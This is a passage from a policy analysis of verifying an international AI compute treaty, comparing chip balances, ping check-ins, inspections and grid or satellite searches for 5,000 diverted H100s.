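A verifier can close a monthly chip balance only after the month ends, and may need another 15 days to collect late records and compare them. A theft would then come to light after 15 days if it happened on the last day of the month and 45 days if it happened on the first, with an average of 30 days. A yearly balance that takes 30 days to close has a delay of 30 to 395 days, or about seven months on average. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, countries would update their registers at least every 90 days, so a balance closed 15 days after each update would have a delay of 15 to 105 days.

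These figures assume that the stolen chips go silent and that the count reveals the loss. If both are true, and thefts are equally likely on any day, the monthly balance reveals the theft before the check-ins do in only about 9 per cent of cases, all of them thefts in the last six days of the month.

Once running, 5,000 H100s would need 2.3 days to finish the training run that the draft treaty bans. But the thief first has to move them, install them and find about 5 megawatts of power, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio. If that takes three weeks, the check-in alarm comes before the first run starts. With a monthly balance, the thief would on average have finished three runs and most of a fourth before the alarm, compared with about 80 runs with a yearly balance.

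The delay also depends on where the chips went missing and on who is keeping the records:

| What happened to the 5,000 chips | Weekly check-ins | Monthly balance | Yearly balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| They left the factory without a record | No alarm | 15–45 days, if the plants count every die | 30–395 days, if the plants count every die |
| They vanished in transit, and the buyer reports it | 60–74 days | 15–45 days | 30–395 days |
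| They vanished in transit, but the buyer signed for them | 60–74 days | 15–45 days, if inspectors look for the chips | 30–395 days, if inspectors look |
| They left a data centre and went silent | 14–21 days | 15–45 days, if the site's records are honest or inspectors look | 30–395 days, on the same condition |
| They left a data centre and still answer from far away | Up to 7 days with a location test; otherwise no alarm | As above | As above |
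| They left a data centre and still answer from nearby | No alarm | As above | As above |
| They left a data centre, and the owner reports them as stored | No alarm | 15–45 days, if inspectors open the boxes | 30–395 days, if inspectors open the boxes |

### Chips that never entered the registry

Check-ins cannot reveal 5,000 chips that left a factory without a record, so detecting them depends on the production figures. If the plants count every die, the loss will show up the next time production is compared with the chips at the sites.

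If the verifier has to estimate the yield instead, the result depends on how good the estimate is. For the fab in the earlier example, with the same 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the verifier's chances of noticing the theft are:

| Standard error of the yield estimate | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | Almost 100 per cent |
| 0.25 points | 95 per cent |
| 0.5 points | 51 per cent |
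| 1 point | 21 per cent |
| 2 points | 11 per cent |

With an error of two points, the count is hardly more useful than check-ins, because 5 of the 11 percentage points are alarms that would have happened even without a diversion.

A thief who spreads the 5,000 dies over twelve monthly batches is even less likely to set off an alarm. The chance falls to about 6 per cent if the yield estimate is off by the same one point in every batch (72,000 dies a year, as calculated earlier).

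A repeated mistake also makes false alarms cluster. Twelve monthly tests with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate should produce 0.6 false alarms a year on average. But a verifier who has overestimated an honest fab's yield could get a false alarm month after month. If the verifier has underestimated the yield, the tests might never raise any alarm, even during a theft.

### Chips lost on the way

Smugglers have many opportunities to divert a chip before it is switched on. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* divides smuggling into four stages: buying the chips, evading customs controls, leaving port, and transshipment (sending goods on through another country). It identifies 11 tactics smugglers might use. A chip can stay in its box, unable to respond to a challenge, through all four stages.

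A check-in system therefore needs a deadline for each chip's first message. Suppose the deadline is 60 days after the chip leaves the factory, with the usual 14-day grace period, and delivery takes up to two weeks. A theft during delivery would trigger an alarm 60 to 74 days later. Sixty days may be too short, because Epoch AI assumes that chips take three months to go from sale to operation, and many honest buyers would then miss the deadline. A 120-day deadline would prevent most of these false alarms, but the alarm would then come four months or more after a theft.

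A count can be much quicker, because the verifier only has to compare what the factory shipped with what the buyer received. A monthly balance would show the difference in 15 to 45 days. If the verifier accepts "still on the road" as an explanation the first time, the delay becomes 45 to 75 days, about the same as with the 60-day deadline. An honest buyer who is waiting for 5,000 chips would probably complain before either method detected the diversion.

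If the buyer is involved in the theft, they will sign for the chips and the paper count will balance. The deadline for a first message is then more useful than the count, unless inspectors visit to check that the chips are there.

More records along the route would let a verifier see the last recorded handover. CNAS (2025) recommends that the US government require companies to notify it when they export or re-export controlled AI chips or transfer their ownership. The alternative is to send people with the chips. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies used to have employees watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. This was expensive and open to abuse, and it is hard to do for millions of chips.

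### Chips taken from a data centre

Check-ins work best after chips are installed. The verifier learns that a chip has stopped checking in even if the data centre's staff stole it, whereas a paper count relies on those staff for its records. If they leave the 5,000 stolen chips on the site's inventory, the monthly balance will show no chips missing.

Inspectors can check chips themselves instead of relying on records that may be false. By the IAEA's sampling formula, they would have to check about 600 of the million chips, picked at random, for a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one of the 5,000 missing chips. Monthly samples would total 7,200 checks a year, which would take about seven inspectors at Shavit's pace of 1,000 chips each per year.

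A verifier can also look for missing chips without waiting for the end of the month. Avellar and Grunewald rate random return requests as highly effective, the same rating they give to ping-based location. Owners must send the chosen chips to an embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If the verifier asks for 20 chips a day, the first request for a missing chip comes after ten days on average, and the owner's deadline passes up to two days later. Detection therefore takes about 12 days on average, compared with 17.5 days for check-ins.

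The drawback is false alarms. If honest owners are late with one chip in 200, they cause as many failed requests as the theft of 5,000 chips would. The requests also burden owners more than pings do. Avellar and Grunewald class the requests as "relatively invasive" and pings as "not invasive".

A stolen chip that keeps checking in is harder to catch, because there are no missed check-ins to notice and a paper count still lists it. A location test can expose it within a week if it is abroad, but not if it is at a secret site nearby.

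A thief might also copy a chip's secret key and leave behind a device that uses it to answer check-ins in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Until such a method works at scale, a verifier worried about copied keys has to send inspectors.

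### Many small alarms or a few large ones

Check-ins cause many small alarms, each for a specific chip. The previous section's 144 false alarms a month add up to 1,728 investigations a year, enough work for two inspectors. At the replacement rates of two real clusters, there would be 4,500 or 15,000 a year. Most investigations are simple, because the owner can usually resolve them by handing over the dead chip.

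A monthly balance leads to at most 12 investigations a year, and a yearly balance to at most one, but each can be large. In the earlier example, 600 of 114,500 chips were unaccounted for, nearly all of them for innocent reasons. At the same rate, a country with a million chips would have an innocent gap of about 5,200 chips, slightly more than the number stolen.

The verifier could clear up every gap, but this would take less work than checking 1,728 dead chips only if inspectors spent under seven and a half person-weeks on each month's gap.

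Or the verifier could investigate only unusually large gaps. Suppose the innocent gap varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 2,000 chips. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate each month, the verifier would investigate an honest country about three times in five years, far less often than with check-ins. But it would have only an 80 per cent chance of noticing a sudden theft of 5,000 chips in the month it happened.

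Check-ins detect a slow theft sooner than the balance does. If a thief takes about 417 chips a month for a year and keeps them offline, the number of silent chips rises from 144 to 561 in the first month, and the owners cannot present the extra 417. The gap in the balance would take a year to grow by 5,000 chips.

A balance can also identify individual chips if the register is complete and inspectors compare serial numbers rather than totals. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the average price of Megaspeed's imports, the difference would buy about 95,000 chips. That is a strong reason to investigate, but the totals don't identify any of the servers or the companies that sold them.

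### When the ranking reverses

The grace period matters most for chips taken from a data centre. With weekly check-ins, the average delay is the grace period plus three and a half days, so a monthly balance is quicker on average once the grace period exceeds about 26 days. A verifier might well choose a grace period that long to reduce false alarms. If the number of false alarms halves with each extra week, as the previous section supposed, a 28-day grace period would cut investigations from 1,728 to 432 a year. The alarm would then come 28 to 35 days after the chips were taken, slightly later on average than with the monthly balance. A yearly balance would be quicker only if the grace period were longer than about seven months.

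The verifier could also speed up the count. If every site sent in an inventory each week and the verifier compared it with the register within three days, the delay would be 3 to 10 days, shorter than for check-ins. But the inventory would also leave out any chip that was broken that day, so the verifier would still need a grace period. An operator could also make up the list unless each chip signed its own entry, which would make the weekly inventory a form of check-in.

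Dishonest site records harm both methods, but they harm counting more than check-ins. An owner who has sold 5,000 chips can report them as stored. If a fifth of the country's chips are in storage, inspectors would need to check about 120 of the stored chips for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Under either method, the detection delay then depends on how often inspectors visit the warehouses.

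Consolidation can be the quickest method if someone is always watching. Scher and Thiergart suggest that declared data centres may need cameras and perimeter controls if routine inspections are too rare to catch people moving chips. The draft treaty requires approval before anyone moves AI chips, so a guard who finds a server in an unannounced lorry could raise the alarm the same day. Constant monitoring is affordable at a large data centre, but not at every office with eight chips.

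Which method is better can also depend on the adversary. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. A state that can copy keys can ensure that its chips never appear to miss a check-in, so cameras and physical inspections are more useful against it than check-ins. Check-ins are probably better against a smuggler who has a few hundred servers and no chip laboratory.

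### CSET's cost simulation

CSET has made the most extensive comparison so far. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling for each what physical inspections and ping-based location would cost and how many diverted chips each method could be expected to detect. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of the scenarios.

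Cost matters a good deal because BIS, the agency that would do the checking, is short of money. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated, and they think even the $450 million requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap.

A rough calculation shows why pings do so well on CSET's measure. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a network of ping servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus a one-time cost of less than $1 million to develop the firmware. If an inspector costs $250,000 a year including travel, checking each chip at Shavit's pace would cost $250. Examining 1,728 dead chips a year would then add about $430,000, for an annual total of $2.9 million to $12.9 million.

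If the 5,000 stolen chips all go silent or fail the location test, the pings flag every one of them. For the same money, inspectors could check between 11,700 and 51,700 randomly chosen chips a year and would find only 59 to 259 of the missing ones. Inspections would find more per dollar only if pings missed at least 95 per cent of the diverted chips, because a server can query a million chips without anyone having to visit them.

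But the number of chips detected per dollar is only one measure. A verifier who mainly wants to know whether anyone is cheating needs to find just one missing chip, and can then search the rest of the site. The monthly sample of 600 chips would cost $1.8 million a year, less than the ping network, and would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the theft each month.

On these assumptions, pings are cheaper than sampling for smaller thefts. To have the same chance of noticing 390 missing chips, inspectors would have to check about 7,650 chips a month, at a cost of $23 million a year. Sampling is cheaper only for thefts larger than somewhere between 700 and 3,100 chips. Checking each chip would cost more than the assumed $250 if inspectors had to travel to a different city for each one.

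CSET ran many scenarios, so its ranking did not depend on one lucky choice of inputs. But more runs cannot correct for something the model leaves out. Feldgoise also says that pings have "serious limitations".

The simulation models enforcement of American export controls, where companies have already sold the chips abroad and the main adversaries are smugglers. Feldgoise describes the aim as finding and disrupting large smuggling rings. A treaty that required owners to consolidate their chips at a few large sites would make each check cheaper, because inspectors could stay at those sites instead of flying between customers. But the verifier would also have to pay for inspectors at fabs and packaging plants, and owners would have to move their smaller clusters.

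CSET compared two ways of checking where exported chips are. It did not test full production accounting, in which a verifier follows every die from the wafer to a declared site. Its result is good evidence that an export-control agency should try pings before routine inspections, but does not show that check-ins are better than production accounting.

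## Can missing chips be found once an alarm is raised?

An alarm from either method means that some chips are not where they should be. Investigators still have to find those chips to stop anyone from using them, and the two alarms give the search different starting points.

### What investigators have to start with

A failed chip balance shows how many chips are missing and that they disappeared between the last count that balanced and the one that didn't. If each plant keeps its own records, the balance may also show the stage of production where they disappeared. Suppose 5,000 dies disappear between testing and packaging in March. Investigators can interview the staff who handled that month's dies, retest the rejects and check the transport records. They also have some time, because the thief still needs memory and packaging before the dies are usable.

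A missed check-in identifies the chip, its registered owner, its last known location and the time of its last reply. Investigators can ask the owner to produce the chip. They can also look for shipments that left the site after the last reply. Electricity bills may help too, because removing 5,000 running H100s from a data centre would cut its load by several megawatts, unless the owner installed something else that used as much power.

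To follow up an alarm, Scher and colleagues would have intelligence and law-enforcement agencies combine supply chain records, mandatory reports, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to places where inspectors suspect a violation. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include challenge inspections, five include protections for whistleblowers and four include human intelligence and interviews. Scher and Thiergart rate spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible, and think they could be in place in less than a year. For export controls, CNAS suggests a whistleblower programme authorised by Congress and a joint team of intelligence and Commerce Department analysts.

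### What would convince a sceptical government?

Suppose the United States accuses China of hiding 5,000 chips, China denies it, and other governments have to decide whom to believe.

If the evidence is that the chip counts don't balance, China could reply that the opening inventory was too high or that a foreign factory's records are wrong. It wouldn't have to explain what happened to any particular chip, because the evidence is only a gap between two totals. The accusation is stronger if the records come from companies with no reason to collude, and stronger still if it includes a list of serial numbers.

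When a chip misses a check-in, anyone with its public key can still confirm that it once signed a valid reply, so China could not plausibly deny that the chip had existed and worked. But China could say that the chip has since broken, or that American servers discarded its replies. Investigators can test the first claim by asking for the broken chip. To guard against the second, both countries could run servers that keep separate logs.

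A government that can't produce 5,000 listed chips has a lot to explain, whichever method raised the alarm. Their absence would not show that anyone had used them for a forbidden training run, but hiding them is itself a violation under the draft treaty. The most convincing evidence would be finding the chips in an undeclared building, where inspectors could match their numbers to the list.

### How large must a hidden site be before it shows?

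Satellites can photograph a building without its government's permission, but they can't see the chips inside. Analysts look mainly for cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this clue weakens as a site gets smaller:

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling visible from outside | How unusual it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres | Only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower |
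| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units next to a 12-metre container | 43 per cent of US commercial buildings have similar units |

Researchers conclude that sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites but have the same problem, and a government can refuse to let them fly over.

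The test behind this threshold was small. Joshua Clymer built a classifier to identify data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Missing all four is compatible with a true detection rate as high as 53 per cent, since a classifier with that rate would miss all four about one time in twenty. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, the range that would include a site with 5,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold depends on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

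Most public searches have been for large sites that nobody was hiding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* studied one data centre in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and found that company announcements did not always match the activity visible from space. Satellite images are therefore a useful check on what owners declare, but analysts often need the owners' statements too. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an assessment that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running at one site, based on turbines that looked connected, the lack of construction around them, and earlier tweets by Elon Musk. Analysts looking for a secret site would not have public statements like these from its owner.

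Even large sites may escape detection if they are deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a seabed site could run 100,000 H100-equivalents, though only under demanding conditions. Heat would probably reveal it only in very shallow or calm water, so the paper recommends underwater microphones and small robot submarines. According to the paper, a mine or an excavated cavity would be easier to maintain than a seabed site, and its construction easier to disguise, but the finished site may be easier to detect.

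Such a site might not need the public grid either. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much.

### Looking for small sites in electricity data

A thief could also spread the chips over many small sites that train one model together. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studied whether such sites could be found by monitoring the American electricity grid. The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s, the draft treaty's limit for unregistered sets.

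Parshall estimates that each H100 in a working server uses about 1 kW, and that cooling adds 60 per cent. At that rate, sixteen would draw about 26 kW, as much as 20 American households use. That would stand out on a home's electricity meter, so the thief would need a commercial or industrial one.

An AI site with its own meter is easy to flag because it uses about the same amount of power day and night. Utilities measure this with the load factor, which is average use divided by peak use. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, while an AI site's is close to 1. In a measured sample of 796 buildings averaging more than 50 kW, only 6 had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. About 943,000 American commercial buildings average more than 25 kW, so if the same share of them had such steady loads, inspectors would have about 7,000 innocent buildings to check. A thief could imitate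 a shop's power use by switching the chips off at night, but would then need twice as many chips to do the same work.

Utilities already find loads of this size. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW, about a seventh of what a 16-chip site needs. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing some 850 gigawatt-hours a year from BC Hydro by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kW each. Before it had smart meters, the utility caught perhaps a tenth of the sites each year. It later cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. It credited its smart-meter programme as a whole, which came to include about 9,000 points where it could compare the power sent down each line with the power it billed.

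Chips that draw power through a larger customer's meter are much harder to find. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice them if the customer's total power use were at least five times that of the chips. About 235,000 American sites use enough power to hide 16 H100s this way. Grid data can narrow the search to these sites, but inspectors then have to visit them.

### How many visits would it take?

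Parshall calculates how many hosts inspectors must visit, chosen at random, for a given chance of finding at least one hidden site:

k = N × (1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)) ÷ d

The number of visits needed depends on the number of possible hosts, the number of hidden sites, the chance that a visit to a host with a hidden site succeeds, and the desired chance of finding at least one site. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, finished within two years, would need about 131 sites of 16 H100s. If every visit to a host with a hidden site succeeds, a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one in those two years takes 2,649 visits a year. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

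That figure depends on several favourable assumptions:

- Every visit to the right host succeeds. If half of them fail, inspectors need 5,297 visits a year.
- The electricity data reveal every site that uses more than a fifth of its host's power. Parshall tested a very simple screen, which flagged a meter if its monthly use rose by at least 20 per cent and stayed up for six months. It missed 17 to 26 per cent of such sites. Allowing for this would multiply the visits by 1.9, or to about 10,000 a year if half the visits also fail.
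- Inspectors know how large the hidden sites are. If they have to search for all sizes from 16 to 2,048 chips, they need about 6,700 visits a year, even if every visit succeeds.
- The sites take their power from the grid, and the inspectors can trust the meter readings. A government that was hiding the chips could falsify those readings.

Smaller runs also take more visits to detect, because they use fewer sites. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs 13 sites, and finding one of them would take about 24,000 visits a year. Two sites could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations within two years. By Parshall's formula, a 95 per cent chance of finding one of those two would take about 91,000 visits a year, three times as many as OSHA makes. Random visits are practical against a very large secret run but not against the smallest runs that the draft treaty bans.

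Two years is also a long time to wait. Parshall chose that period because a treaty would slow AI progress, and a secret run that took longer would be out of date by the time it finished. Inspectors who made their 2,649 annual visits at a steady pace would have about an even chance of finding a site in the first six months. But a thief with more chips could finish the run sooner.

How much certainty the inspectors need depends on what the thief stands to gain. In Parshall's model, a rational cheat goes ahead if

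chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A government that valued a secret model at nine times the penalty would be deterred only if it had at least a 90 per cent chance of being caught.

### Searching for 5,000 missing H100s

An alarm makes the search more manageable, because the inspectors know roughly how many chips to look for. At Parshall's 1.6 kW per chip, 5,000 H100s would draw 8 MW. The thief could install them in one building or divide them among several. With the host numbers that Parshall's results imply, the formula gives the following totals, again if every visit succeeds:

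| Chips at each site | Hidden sites | Power at each site | Possible American hosts | Visits for a 95 per cent chance of finding one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 313 | 26 kW | 235,000 | 2,200 |
| 128 | 40 | 205 kW | 21,000 | 1,500 |
| 2,048 | 3 | 3.3 MW | 700 | 440 |

Each visit is less likely to succeed when sites are smaller, but there are more sites to find, so the total number of visits needed rises only about fivefold. An agency as large as OSHA could make 2,200 visits in less than a month if it did nothing else.

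Small sites have other drawbacks for a thief. Parshall estimates that each one needs a technician's visit about once a year, and says that electricians, internet providers and building staff may notice the unusual equipment. Any of them could become a whistleblower. If the thief stays within the draft treaty's memory limit to avoid attention, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs 298 sites of 16 chips instead of 131.

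A 16-chip site is lawful on its own, so an inspector would have to show that its chips were working with others elsewhere or were among the missing ones. With a list of the chips that had missed check-ins, the inspector could identify missing chips immediately. After a failed balance, the inspector could identify them only if the verifier had tracked serial numbers.

Automatic monitoring of the grid might eventually be quicker than visits. Training makes a chip's power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm, and Parshall added recordings of real training jobs to measurements from two California campuses. A detector usually found the rhythm of 16 chips if they were all connected to one of the three wires that carry power to a building, but mostly missed it if they were spread evenly over all three. False alarms are another problem. If each of the country's 200,000 local power lines produced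 one a day, investigators would face six million a month.

### What could happen before the chips are found?

The 5,000 stolen H100s can perform about 4.3 × 10²³ operations a day at half their peak speed, the rate the treaty draft assumes. They would reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations in 2.3 days and 10²⁵ in 23 days. A run of 10²⁶ would take about 234 days, or 292 at the 40 per cent of peak speed that Parshall assumes. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which the stolen chips could perform in a little over nine days.

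In the previous section's example, weekly check-ins raised the alarm 17.5 days after the theft on average, and the thief needed three weeks to install the chips. The first run would then start three and a half days after the alarm, and the damage would depend on how long the search took:

| Time from alarm to discovery | Operations performed | Banned runs of 10²⁴ completed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11 |
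| 90 days | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | About 37 |
| One year | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 154 |

Nobody has published typical search times for hidden AI chips. Parshall cites a Russian report that illegal cryptocurrency mines, which also run computers around the clock, take from several weeks to several months to find. The Megaspeed discrepancy had still not been publicly resolved a year after Nvidia's audit.

With a monthly balance, the alarm would come 12.5 days later on average, enough time for about five more banned runs. A search that took 90 days instead of 30 would allow about 26 more. So once the grace period is reasonably short, a verifier may gain more from a quicker search than from a quicker alarm. Check-ins could speed up the search by providing the missing chips' identities and last known locations, though nobody has measured how much time this would save.

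Expiring licences would limit the damage even if nobody found the chips. A seven-day licence would run out while the thief was still installing the chips, so they couldn't complete any run. If the owner had renewed 30-day licences just before the theft, the chips would have nine days of use left after installation, enough for three banned runs and most of a fourth. A licence that limits operations instead of time wouldn't run down while the chips were in boxes. With a week's allowance left, the chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about three banned runs, whenever the thief switched them on.

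Licences would also stop chips that never entered the registry, because nobody could renew their licences. But a government that makes its own chips in secret could leave out the lock that enforces the licence.
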